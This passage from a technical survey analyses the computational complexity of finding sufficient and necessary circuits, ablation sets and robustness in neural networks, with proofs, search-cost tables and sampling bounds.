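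The second change also repairs the proof for global patching. The published proof makes the hidden copies output 1 on every input, including y, so patching from y would change nothing and the query would be trivial. With a single input neuron, the only inputs are 0 and 1. When x = 0, x and y are the same and the requirement holds automatically, so the global query has the same answer as the local query for x = 1.

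Adolfi and colleagues also list the maximum bias as bounded in the patching proof. This holds only for signed values, whose maximum is 1. The output neuron's bias is −(|V| − 1), where |V| is the number of vertices, so the largest absolute value grows with the graph. One can bound the absolute values too by dividing each AND neuron's bias and incoming weights by the number of copies it reads, setting each NOT neuron's bias to 1/|V|, and setting the output bias to −(1 − 1/(2|V|)). The network then behaves as before and no weight or bias exceeds 1 in absolute value, although the fractions need more digits as the graph grows.

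Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Unless FPT = W[1], no polynomial-time algorithm for ablation, clamping or patching can guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest. For sufficient circuits, the corresponding result rules out approximation schemes but not every constant-factor approximation.

### Why small necessary circuits are hard even to check

In the hitting set problem, which came up earlier with blocking sets, the goal is to choose at most k elements that include at least one from every given set. The network in the proof has an element neuron for each element and a set neuron for each set. Each set neuron is an AND, active only if all the set's elements are present. The output is 1 if any set neuron is active, so every sufficient circuit contains some set neuron and all its elements. If k element neurons include at least one from every such circuit, they form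 a hitting set. Any set neuron in a solution can be replaced with one of that set's elements.

Hitting set is W[2]-hard with respect to k, so finding a necessary circuit is too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a necessary circuit whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

For ablation, one can try all the small sets, because each takes a single run to check. This does not work for necessary circuits. A candidate S is necessary only if no sufficient circuit avoids it, and running the network without S tests only the circuit that keeps all the remaining neurons. If that circuit gives the wrong output, removing more neurons might still restore the right output, so checking S means searching through all the circuits that avoid it.

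Even for a single neuron, this search can be as hard as satisfiability. Take a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals to hold, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Build a three-layer network with one input, set to 1, and the following neurons:

1. A hidden neuron for each variable and another for its negation, all of which output 1.
2. One extra hidden neuron, z, which also outputs 1.
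3. An output neuron for each clause, with bias −½ and a weight of 1 from each of the clause's three literals.
4. An output neuron for each variable, with bias 1½, weights of −1 from the variable and its negation, and a weight of 1 from z.

The whole network outputs 1 on every input. A sufficient circuit without z must keep at least one literal from every clause and cannot keep both a variable and its negation. Such a circuit exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so z is necessary exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

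No other hidden neuron in this network is necessary on its own, because removing one literal neuron from the full network leaves every output at 1. An algorithm that finds necessary circuits of size 1 in polynomial time would therefore decide satisfiability, and P would equal NP. So the local necessary-circuit query is very probably not even in XP with respect to k. By comparison, finding a single neuron whose ablation changes the output takes one run per neuron.

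The check becomes easy if adding neurons never breaks a sufficient circuit. If some circuit that avoids S is sufficient, then the circuit of all neurons outside S is sufficient too, so it is enough to run that one circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* requires this property, so each of its blocking sets is a necessary circuit that a single test can identify.

### Robustness as the complement of ablation

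If H contains all the removable neurons, a network fails to be robust exactly when it has an ablation set of at most k neurons. Local robustness is therefore coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every no answer has evidence checkable in polynomial time, and here the evidence is a set of neurons whose removal changes the output. The parameterized hardness of ablation also carries over to robustness, for the same parameters. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate to within a fixed number of neurons the largest k for which a network is robust.

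Global robustness is not the complement of global ablation. A global ablation set must change the output on every input, but global robustness fails if some removal changes the output on even one input. That removal and input can be checked in one run, so global robustness is also in coNP. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is coNP-hard but show membership only in a larger class.

### Searching every subset of a region

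All of this hardness assumes that the neurons may come from anywhere in the network. If H is small, an algorithm can test every possible removal:

1. Run the network on x and store the output.
2. List all subsets of H that contain at most k neurons.
3. For each subset, set its neurons to zero, run the network on x again and compare the output with the stored one.
4. Answer no as soon as an output differs, or yes if none does.

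A region of |H| neurons has 2^|H| subsets, so the algorithm takes at most about 2^|H| · nᶜ steps, where nᶜ is the number of steps in one run. Robustness for one input is therefore FPT with respect to |H|. A larger network makes each run slower but adds no subsets. Adolfi and colleagues use the looser bound |H| · |H|^|H|, which is enough to prove the theorem but greatly overstates the work. For 20 neurons, it gives about 2 × 10²⁷ subsets, but the true number is 1,048,576.

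The algorithm needs only a way to remove a unit and run the network, so it also works for attention heads, the components a transformer uses to move information between positions in a text. GPT-2 Small has 144 of them. The table assumes a thousand forward passes (runs of the network) per second.

| Search | Forward passes for one input | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All subsets of 10 units | 1,024 | 1 second |
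| All subsets of 20 units | 1.05 million | 17 minutes |
| All subsets of 30 units | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| All subsets of 40 units | 1.1 × 10¹² | 35 years |
| Sets of up to 3 among 144 heads | 497,784 | 8 minutes |
| Sets of up to 4 among 144 heads | 17.7 million | 5 hours |
| Sets of up to 5 among 144 heads | 499 million | 6 days |
| All subsets of 144 heads | 2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³² years |

Each unit added to the region doubles the number of subsets a full search must test, so the search becomes impractical somewhere between 30 and 40 units. Limiting how many units are removed at once allows a much larger region. With 144 heads, testing every set of three is easy, and testing every set of five is feasible for a few inputs.

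For the global query, the algorithm repeats every comparison on all binary inputs. With m input neurons this takes 2^|H| · 2ᵐ comparisons, so the query is FPT with respect to |H| and m together. A region of 20 neurons in a network with 20 inputs needs about 10¹² comparisons.

Adolfi and colleagues state in their main text that |H| alone is also enough for the global query, but their summary of results leaves this case open and their proof uses both parameters. A small example shows that |H| alone is not enough unless P = NP. The example again uses a formula with three literals per clause, and the network's inputs are the truth values of the formula's variables. The network has one hidden neuron for each clause, which outputs 1 if the input violates the clause and 0 otherwise, and one more hidden neuron v, which always outputs 1. The output neuron computes v minus the number of violated clauses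 minus ½.

The network outputs 1 exactly when the input satisfies the formula, but without v it always outputs 0. Removing v therefore changes the output on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so global robustness is coNP-hard even when H contains a single neuron. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a similar result about removing inputs. Given a system described by a logic circuit, it is coNP-complete to decide whether one of its inputs can be removed without changing any of its decisions, even if the system has only two possible actions.

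### What a search of the region guarantees

The same enumeration solves local ablation, clamping and patching when the candidates must come from H. For ablation, the algorithm returns the first subset whose removal changes the output. For clamping, it fixes the neurons in each subset at r instead of zero. For patching, it runs the network once on y, stores the values of the neurons in H, and inserts each subset's values into a run on x. If the algorithm tests smaller subsets first, its answer is a smallest solution within H. All three queries are FPT with respect to |H|. Using a finite list of inputs multiplies the running time by at most the length of the list.

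Limiting the candidates to H does not make necessary circuits easier to find, because it does not limit the circuits that might avoid those candidates. In the three-layer network above, a region that contains only z has size 1, but checking whether z is necessary still requires solving satisfiability.

If removing some neurons in H changes the output, they are an ablation set for the whole network, because every neuron outside H was running normally. A failed search shows only that H contains no ablation set. In the five-neuron network with x = 1, for example, H = {A, C} contains none, since B keeps the output at 1 even when both are removed. The network still has the ablation set {A, B}, but B lies outside H. Similarly, the smallest solution within H may be larger than the smallest in the whole network.

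The guarantee also depends on the value that replaces the neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this on circuits in vision networks that had been found by setting the other components to zero. When those components could instead take any values reachable over a range of inputs, only 38 to 58 per cent of the circuits on each of the four datasets stayed within the permitted distance of the network's output. Circuits that a formal verifier had checked over the whole range all passed, but each took between about 3 and 90 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for zero-patching.

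### Choosing the region

The theorem takes H as given, but in practice a researcher has to choose it, often by testing units one at a time and keeping those with the largest effects. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) uses this method to look for attention heads whose removal improves a language model's performance on a task. It removes each head in turn, selects the ten whose removal gives the best results, and tests every combination of up to three of those ten.

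There are 175 such combinations, including the ten single heads they have already tested. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, the whole procedure takes 837 evaluations, each on up to 2,000 examples. Testing every set of up to three heads in the model would take about 51 million evaluations. The selected heads improved accuracy on separate test examples for all twelve pairs of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The search is exhaustive within the ten heads, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may not find the best combination in the model.

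This kind of screening tends to miss units that back each other up. In the five-neuron network with x = 1, removing A or B alone has no effect, so both look as unimportant as C. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a pair an OR gate, because either path is enough, and shows that methods which disrupt components in a normal run find only part of an OR gate, or none of it. The opposite test starts from a disrupted run and restores components to their normal values. Restoring either A or B brings the output back to 1, so this test finds both, but it can miss AND gates, where several components must be present together. A region that includes the units found by either test is therefore safer than one built from removals alone.

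Backup units also occur in trained models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user, and reports three heads in two layers that can substitute for one another. It also identifies a head that the experimenters found only by ablating it, not by measuring attention patterns, so a region chosen from attention patterns alone would have left it out.

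Another way to account for backups is to update the scores as units are removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment on a transformer with 48 heads, 17 of which caused substantial drops in performance when removed individually. The experimenters then removed the least important heads step by step and retested the rest after each removal. Once one of two interchangeable heads is gone, removing the other lowers performance, so its score rises. For 48 heads, this takes at most 1,176 evaluations.

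Some methods estimate the importance of components without removing each one. This requires less computation, but the region to be searched then depends on the quality of the estimate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two such methods, EAP-IG and RelP, by removing the top 10 per cent of components that each selects. When the replacement value was zero, EAP-IG averaged 0.56 and RelP 0.11 on a measure of how necessary these components were. With average values as replacements, the scores were 0.59 and 0.14. The choice of method mattered much more here than the replacement value. Even an exhaustive search of the region cannot correct a poor selection, because it never tests the components left out.

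A region can also be a structural part of the network, such as a layer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) disrupts randomly chosen groups of four, six or eight heads in one eight-head layer at a time, with three samples for each size. Eight heads have 256 subsets, so testing all of them would take about 28 times as many runs. This would give a guarantee for that layer on the inputs tested, but it would not detect a backup in another layer.

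The region may have to be very large to include such backups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads into communities and examines induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In some models, removing the five heads that most clearly perform induction has little effect because others compensate. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the relevant community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing all of it destroyed 97.1 per cent of the model's gain on repeated text, while removing the same number of heads from the rest of the model destroyed 2.9 per cent. Testing every set of up to three heads in this community would take about 14.5 million forward passes per input, or four hours at a thousand passes a second, and testing every subset would take about 10¹³³ passes.

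## How many inputs the query covers

A circuit that matches the network on one input may fail on the next. A researcher who wants to explain a behaviour in general must therefore decide which inputs the query should cover. The difficulty depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- the number of example inputs on which the circuit has to match the network, written t
- the number of input neurons, written d
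- whether each input neuron takes only the values 0 and 1 or any real number.

The number of input neurons and the number of inputs a query covers can vary independently. A query about a network with 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, can cover a single image, while a query about a network with two input neurons can cover a thousand inputs.

### A list of examples

The bounded sufficient-circuit query is NP-complete even with one example, as the clique network showed, so limiting the number of examples does not help make the search tractable. With t examples the query stays in NP, because checking a proposed circuit takes t runs instead of one.

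Finding a smallest circuit can be easy for one input but hard for a list of inputs. In a three-layer network with one output neuron, sorting the hidden neurons by their contributions finds a smallest circuit for a single input. For a list, the problem can encode vertex cover. Given a graph, we can build a network of this kind with an input neuron for each vertex, a hidden neuron that copies it, and an output neuron that outputs 1 if any hidden neuron is active. The list has one input for each edge, in which the edge's two vertices are 1 and all the others are 0. A circuit is correct on the whole list only if it keeps the hidden neuron for at least one end of every edge, so finding a smallest circuit means finding a smallest vertex cover.

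For the earlier graph with edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, a circuit for any one example needs one hidden neuron, and a circuit for all four examples needs two, such as those for vertices 1 and 3. The query becomes easy again if it covers all 16 possible inputs. For the input in which only vertex 1 is active, the circuit must keep that vertex's hidden neuron. The same holds for the other vertices, so only the whole network is sufficient. Adding inputs can make a query harder or easier, but it never makes the smallest circuit smaller.

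### Checking a circuit on every Boolean input

A circuit may be wrong on only one of the 2ᵈ Boolean inputs. That input can be hard to find, as in the earlier global robustness example, where the network outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a given formula.

The bare circuit keeps only the input and output neurons. Its output neuron receives no signal and has a bias of −½, so it outputs 0 on every input. The bare circuit matches the network on all inputs exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking one proposed circuit against all Boolean inputs is therefore coNP-complete, even if the circuit has no hidden neurons.

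### Choosing a circuit for every Boolean input

The global query adds a search among circuits to this check, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that the combination is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They start from the minimum DNF tautology problem, which is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The formulas in this problem are made of terms with up to three literals each. A term is true when all its literals are true, and the formula is true when at least one term is. A formula that is true for every assignment is a tautology. Given a tautology and a number k, the problem asks whether some k of its terms form a tautology on their own.

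For a formula with v variables and T terms, the network has five layers:

1. An input neuron for each variable.
2. Two neurons for each variable, one that copies it and one that reverses it.
3. An AND neuron for each term, which reads the term's literals, and one guard neuron, which reads every neuron in layer 2 with weight 1 and has bias −(v − 1).
4. A second AND neuron for each term, which reads the term's first neuron and the guard.
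5. An output neuron, which outputs 1 if any neuron in layer 4 is active.

The guard makes the size of the circuit depend only on the number of terms. On every input, exactly v of the 2v neurons in layer 2 output 1, so the guard computes v − (v − 1) = 1. If a circuit leaves out one of these 2v neurons, then on any input where that neuron would output 1, the guard outputs 0 and so does the circuit. The network always outputs 1, because the formula is a tautology. A sufficient circuit must therefore keep every neuron in the first two layers, the guard and the output, a total of 3v + 2 neurons. With a budget of 3v + 2k + 2, it can also keep the two neurons for each of k terms. On every input, at least one of these terms must be true, so together they form a tautology.

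With the variables x and y and the four terms "x and y", "x and not y", "not x" and "not y", the network has 16 neurons. Only "x and y" is true when both variables are true, and only "not x" is true when x is false and y is true, so both terms are needed. Either of the other two covers the remaining input, where x is true and y is false. The smallest selection therefore has three terms, and the smallest circuit has 14 neurons. A circuit that keeps every term except "not x" is correct on three of the four inputs.

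For every formula, the network has five layers and no weight above 1, so limiting depth and weights does not put the query in NP. A polynomial-time translation of the global query into satisfiability would imply that NP equals Σ₂ᵖ, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

A solver can still work in rounds. It finds a circuit that is correct on a list of inputs, searches for an input on which that circuit fails, adds it to the list, and repeats until it finds no such input. Each round solves one NP problem and makes one coNP check, for which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a formal verifier. Every round except the last adds a new input, so the process ends, but it may take exponentially many rounds.

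### A small number of Boolean input neurons

If d is small, an algorithm can check a circuit by running it on all 2ᵈ inputs, which makes the check FPT with respect to d. As with the subsets of a region, running every input becomes impractical somewhere between 30 and 40 input neurons. The image with 784 black-or-white pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

The global query can also be written as one large satisfiability problem. Each neuron has a true-or-false variable for whether the circuit keeps it. The formula contains a copy of the network's calculation for every input, with the neurons' values written as binary numbers, and all the copies share these variables. Further clauses require the right output in every copy and at most u neurons in the circuit. For a network of 1,000 neurons, the copies contain about a million neuron values at d = 10, a billion at d = 20 and a trillion at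 d = 30.

The translation takes time 2ᵈ · nᶜ, so the global query is in NP if d is constant or grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A small d does not guarantee that the resulting formula is easy to solve. The clique network has a single input neuron, and its global query is NP-hard.

Adolfi and colleagues count the input neurons in the circuit size u, and a circuit must keep all of them, so the number of input neurons d cannot exceed u. Testing every circuit of at most u neurons on every input therefore takes at most about nᵘ · 2ᵘ runs, which puts the global query in XP with respect to u. This argument would fail if u counted only hidden neurons, because the bare circuit has none and checking it is already coNP-complete.

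### Random inputs

When 2ᵈ inputs are too many to test, a researcher can test the circuit on a random sample. Suppose a circuit gives the wrong output on at least 1 per cent of inputs. It passes one random test with probability at most 0.99, and m independent tests with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. To make this bound at most 1 per cent, m must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.99), or about 458.2. So testing 459 random inputs detects such a circuit with probability at least 99 per cent, regardless of the number of possible inputs or the size of the network.

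This calculation requires the researcher to choose the circuit before drawing the sample. A search that uses the sample to select a circuit may find one that happens to fit those 459 inputs. To rule this out, the sample has to expose every bad circuit at once. A network with 1,000 removable neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and the probability that at least one bad circuit passes is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

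2¹⁰⁰⁰ · 0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.01

Since 0.99ᵐ is at most e^(−m/100), m = 100 · (1,000 · ln 2 + ln 100), or about 69,800 inputs, is enough. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of circuits, so the sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, about 694,000 inputs are enough. If the search considers only circuits with at most ten of the 1,000 removable neurons, about 5,900 are enough.

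Using separate samples for searching and testing takes less computation. The search can use any list of inputs, and the researcher then tests the circuit it returns on 459 fresh ones. If the circuit fails and the researcher tries again, each new candidate needs another fresh sample, and the chance of accepting a bad circuit adds up over the attempts.

Both calculations assume that the circuit makes no errors on the sample. Circuits for trained networks often do make errors, and then it is more useful to estimate the error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, shows that 26,492 inputs are enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence.

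Sampling replaces "all inputs" with a list, which lowers the query from Σ₂ᵖ to NP, but finding a small circuit that fits the list is still NP-hard. The guarantee is also weaker because it allows rare errors. If a formula with 20 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment, the bare circuit in the satisfiability network is wrong on one input in 1,048,576, and a sample of 459 random inputs has about a 0.04 per cent chance of including that input. The 1 per cent error bound also holds only for the distribution the sample came from, so a circuit tested on ordinary prompts may fail far more often on unusual ones.

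### Real-valued inputs

With real-valued inputs, even a network with one input neuron has infinitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm cannot test them all. It can instead use the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions within which each neuron stays either on or off, so in each region the sum at the output neuron is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

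The regions of a network with one hidden layer are easy to count. With two input neurons, the inputs form a plane, and each hidden neuron switches between on and off along a straight line. The nth line crosses at most n − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into at most n pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The undivided plane is one region, so n lines produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions. With 100 hidden neurons, at most 1 + 5,050 = 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns occupy a region of the plane.

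With d input neurons, the lines become flat surfaces of dimension d − 1, and the maximum number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose i" for i from 0 to d. For fixed d, this grows like nᵈ. Within each region, the neurons of a second hidden layer also switch along flat surfaces, which cut the region again. The table gives upper bounds for 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Input neurons | Regions with one hidden layer | Regions with two hidden layers |
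|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,201 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 25.5 million |
| 3 | 166,751 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

This makes an exact check possible. With one hidden layer, the circuit's hidden neurons have the same values as in the full network, so the same regions apply to both. In each region, the algorithm searches for a point where the network's output sum is positive and the circuit's is not, and for a point where the reverse holds. Each search is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and can be solved in polynomial time. For two input neurons, 100 hidden neurons and one output, the check requires at most 10,102 linear programs.

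In deeper networks, removing a neuron can change where later neurons switch, so the algorithm has to divide the space for the network and the circuit together. This at most doubles the number of surfaces in each layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists the regions one layer at a time. It stores the inequalities that define each region and the linear function that the network computes there. With h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the running time is about n^(hd) times a polynomial in the length of the network's description, which is polynomial if h and d are both fixed.

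For fixed depth and a fixed number of real-valued inputs, the global circuit query is in NP. It remains NP-hard even with one input neuron and four layers, because the clique network still works when its vertex neurons don't depend on the input.

The same method can check a circuit on part of a large input space. If the inputs of interest lie on a straight line between two examples, a single number gives the position on the line, and the first layer can be rewritten to take that number as its input. The check then has d = 1, even if the original network has hundreds of input neurons. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the check divides the line into at most 101 pieces and covers every point on it. This does not work for curved sets of inputs, such as the set of realistic images.

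### Why the number of real inputs stays in the exponent

For Boolean inputs, checking a circuit takes 2ᵈ runs, and the size of the network affects only how long each run takes. For real inputs, the region method takes about n^(hd) steps, so for fixed depth it is XP with respect to d but not FPT. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output for some real input is W[1]-hard with respect to d, so the difficulty is not specific to the region method. They and others had posed this as an open problem earlier in 2025.

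The proof uses a version of clique in which each vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has one input neuron for each colour, so d = k. Each vertex has its own whole number, and an input selects a vertex by taking that number as its value. Each group of three hidden neurons forms a narrow spike, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. One set of spikes raises the output when an input equals the number of a vertex of its colour. Another set raises it when two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two vertices joined by an edge.

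The vertex numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum. A single sum therefore identifies an edge, which is useful because each neuron in the first hidden layer computes only one weighted sum of the inputs.

For example, suppose two red vertices are numbered 1 and 2, a blue vertex 4 and a green vertex 8. Edges join red 1 to blue, red 1 to green, blue to green, and red 2 to blue. At the input (1, 4, 8), all three values match vertices and their pairwise sums, 5, 9 and 12, all match edges, so the spikes add up to 6. At (2, 4, 8), the red and green values sum to 10, which matches no edge, so the spikes add up to 5. With an output bias of −5, the result is positive only if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour.

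Inputs between the vertex numbers cannot produce a false positive. If every spike is nonzero, each input lies within ⅛ of a vertex number, so each sum of two inputs lies within ¼ of the sum for those two vertices. The edge spikes are narrow enough that a nonzero value from one means an edge joins the two vertices. Without a suitable clique, at least one spike is therefore 0, and the total is at least one below the maximum.

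The result applies to circuits because the bare circuit in this network always outputs 0, so it matches the network on all real inputs exactly when the graph has no such clique. An algorithm that checked circuits in time f(d) · nᶜ would therefore find cliques in FPT time, even if it worked only for networks with one hidden layer.

The problem gets harder with more layers. Froese and colleagues show that it is W[h]-hard with respect to d when there are h hidden layers. They also derive lower bounds on the exponent by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, after their paper appeared. The W[h]-hardness result does not depend on that hypothesis.

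Some questions about real-valued inputs are easier. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output takes about (d + 1)ᵈ · nᶜ steps, so the problem is FPT in d. With a second hidden layer, it also becomes hard for the parameter d.

A check could still be fast for a trained network with few regions. Froese and colleagues write that it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions small, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

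### One real input and many layers

If depth is unlimited, a query over a single real input can be NP-hard. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the question of whether a network with one input and one output ever gives a nonzero value.

Their proof turns one real number into a truth assignment. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, and the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 can encode any of them. For three variables, 5/8 is 0.101 in binary, which makes the first and third variables true and the second false.

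The first part of the network extracts the digits one at a time. The first digit is 1 exactly when 2x − 1 is at least 0. To compute this digit, the network multiplies 2x − 1 by 2ⁿ⁻¹, adds 1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. For x = 5/8, this gives 4 · ¼ + 1 = 2, which is clipped to 1. Subtracting the digit from 2x leaves ¼, or 0.01 in binary, and the next step extracts the second digit in the same way. Each step depends on the digits before it, so the number of layers grows with the number of variables.

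The second part evaluates the formula. An unnegated literal has the value of its variable's digit, and a negated literal has 1 minus that value. The value of a clause is the largest value among its literals, and the value of the formula is the smallest value among its clauses. For an input that encodes an assignment, the result is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

Other real inputs can produce values strictly between 0 and 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding these values to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false. None of that clause's literals was above ½ before rounding, so the result is at most ½ for every input. A last neuron doubles the result, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so the network outputs zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 if it is satisfiable.

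If this value feeds an output neuron with bias −½, the bare circuit again always outputs 0. The circuit has only two neurons, one input and one output, but checking it against all real inputs is coNP-hard. If the input were Boolean, two runs would be enough to check it.

Limiting the number of layers removes this hardness, because a network with one real input and h hidden layers has at most (n + 1)ʰ regions. Depth did not matter in this way in the search for a circuit on a single input. The number of layers is still in the exponent, which is probably unavoidable. Froese and colleagues prove in the extended version of their paper, from September 2026, that with one input the positivity problem is hard for every level W[1], W[2] and so on when the number of layers is the parameter.

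### Writing queries in a logical language

Grohe and colleagues study these limits as part of a larger project that treats a trained network as a database users can query. A researcher would state a question as a formula in a query language, and a general program would answer it without a new algorithm for each question.

One such language treats the network as a black box. Its formulas can refer to real numbers and to the network's function f, but not to individual neurons. For example, the formula "there is an x such that f(x) ≠ 0" states that the network is nonzero on some input. Adding a second function symbol g for the circuit would make it possible to check the circuit with a formula stating that, for some x, one output sum is positive and the other is not.

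Another language, FO(SUM), describes the network's internal structure. Its formulas can refer to neurons, compare weights and add up values over neurons, but they cannot refer directly to the infinitely many real-valued inputs. Even so, for networks with one output, a fixed number of inputs and a fixed depth, FO(SUM) can express every yes-or-no question from the black-box language that uses only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. Earlier work that Grohe and colleagues build on proves this by constructing the network's linear regions inside the logic. Evaluating a fixed FO(SUM) formula takes polynomial time, so answering each of these questions does too.

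FO(SUM) has no recursion, so each formula can evaluate a network only through a fixed number of layers. Grohe and colleagues add recursion and define a restricted version, scalar IFP(SUM), whose formulas can still be evaluated in polynomial time. It can evaluate networks of any depth, but it cannot express "there is an x such that f(x) ≠ 0" unless P = NP, because deciding this is NP-hard even for networks with one input.

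A circuit query must be written in a language that can refer to neurons, because two networks can compute the same function but contain different circuits, and a black-box formula cannot be used to distinguish them. For a given depth and k, FO(SUM) can express the local query as "there are k neurons such that the network restricted to them gives the same output on x". Evaluating this formula by trying every choice of neurons takes about nᵏ runs, the same as direct enumeration, and the formula gets longer as k increases.

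## Network width, sparse wiring and numerical precision

Circuit queries are FPT in the total number of neurons, and therefore in depth and width together, but only because brute force can search a small network. For a global query, the algorithm runs every circuit on every Boolean input, which takes at most 4^U runs in a network of U neurons. A network with 30 hidden neurons has about a billion circuits, and one with 50 hidden layers of four neurons each has 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

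Adolfi and colleagues leave width alone unclassified, because their clique network gets wider as the graph grows.

### Narrow networks and small circuits

Bounding the width helps when the circuit is also small. This follows from a direct argument, not a published theorem. Each layer of an MLP takes input only from the layer before it, so if a circuit keeps no neurons in some hidden layer, nothing before that layer affects the output. A smallest circuit therefore has no neurons before such a gap, and its hidden neurons occupy consecutive layers ending at the last hidden layer.

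If the circuit has at most h hidden neurons, they all lie in the last h hidden layers. In a network of width w, these layers contain at most hw neurons. For h = 5 and w = 4, there are 20 candidate neurons and 21,700 circuits to test, regardless of the network's depth. The local query is therefore FPT for width and circuit size together.

The result is of limited use. A circuit that carries information from the input needs at least one neuron in every layer, so in a network with more than five hidden layers, the output of a circuit with five hidden neurons cannot depend on the input. Such a circuit can be sufficient only because the local query concerns a single input. The argument also fails for transformers, where residual connections carry signals past a layer.

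### Searching layer by layer

For larger circuits in narrow networks, an algorithm can work through the layers in order. It relies on the fact that later layers depend on earlier ones only through the current layer's activations, the values its neurons output. For one input, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with the values of the input neurons.
2. For each stored vector of activations, compute what every neuron in the next layer would output.
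3. Try each choice of neurons to keep in that layer, set the others to zero, and store the resulting vector with the number of neurons kept so far.
4. If several choices lead to the same vector, store only the one with the fewest neurons.
5. After the last hidden layer, compute the output for each stored vector and return the smallest circuit that gives the right one.

Suppose a network has two hidden layers, and neurons A and B in the first layer both output 1. In the second layer, C outputs 1 only if A and B both do, and D copies A. The output neuron outputs 1 if C or D does. After the second layer, the algorithm has stored four vectors.

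| Activations of C and D | Smallest choice of hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0 |
| 0, 1 | A, D | 1 |
| 1, 0 | A, B, C | 1 |
| 1, 1 | A, B, C, D | 1 |

Choosing A, B and D also gives the activations 0 and 1, but the algorithm discards this choice because it uses three neurons. The smallest sufficient circuit has two hidden neurons, A and D.

Suppose each neuron can take at most q different values in any circuit. A layer of w neurons then has at most q^w vectors of activations, and for each there are at most 2^w choices of which neurons to keep in the next layer. With w = 4, q = 2 and 50 hidden layers, a layer-by-layer search examines at most 16 · 16 · 50 = 12,800 transitions, compared with 2²⁰⁰ circuits for brute force. The local query is therefore FPT for w and q together, at any depth. The input is known, so only the hidden layers count towards w, and the network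 can have hundreds of input neurons.

The table gives upper bounds for 50 hidden layers, at a billion transitions a second.

| Width | Values per neuron | Vectors per layer | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 12,800 | Under a millisecond |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 52 million | 0.05 seconds |
| 20 | 2 | 1 million | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 15 hours |
| 4 | 256 | 4.3 billion | 3.4 × 10¹² | 57 minutes |
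| 4 | 65,536 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²² | 470,000 years |

The last two rows correspond to activations of 8 and 16 bits. Any network that runs in a fixed number format has a fixed q, so in theory the query is FPT in width for all such networks. In practice, 16-bit activations already make the query impractical at width 4.

Binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, suit the method better. Removing a neuron adds a third possible value, 0, so a layer of width w has at most 3^w possible activation vectors. The most similar published algorithm, in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025), also works on binarized networks. It computes feature-attribution scores by merging the layers one at a time, in about R^w times a polynomial number of steps, where R bounds how many incoming signals a neuron needs to switch on.

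### More than one input

If the circuit has to work on m example inputs, the algorithm must store the activations for all of them together, because the circuit must keep the same neurons for every input. The number of possible activation vectors then grows to q^(wm). With w = 4 and q = 2, three examples give at most 4,096 vectors, and ten give about 10¹².

This growth is bounded because the algorithm can drop redundant examples. The input neurons always stay, so a neuron in the first hidden layer computes the same value in every circuit that keeps it. If two inputs produce the same values throughout that layer, every circuit gives them the same output, and the algorithm needs only one of them. The layer has at most q^w combinations of values, so at most q^w examples remain, however long the original list. For w = 3 and q = 2, that is eight examples and about 17 million vectors per layer.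 The query is still FPT for w and q at larger widths, but the bound is no longer practical at w = 4 and q = 2, where there are 16 examples and 2⁶⁴ vectors per layer.

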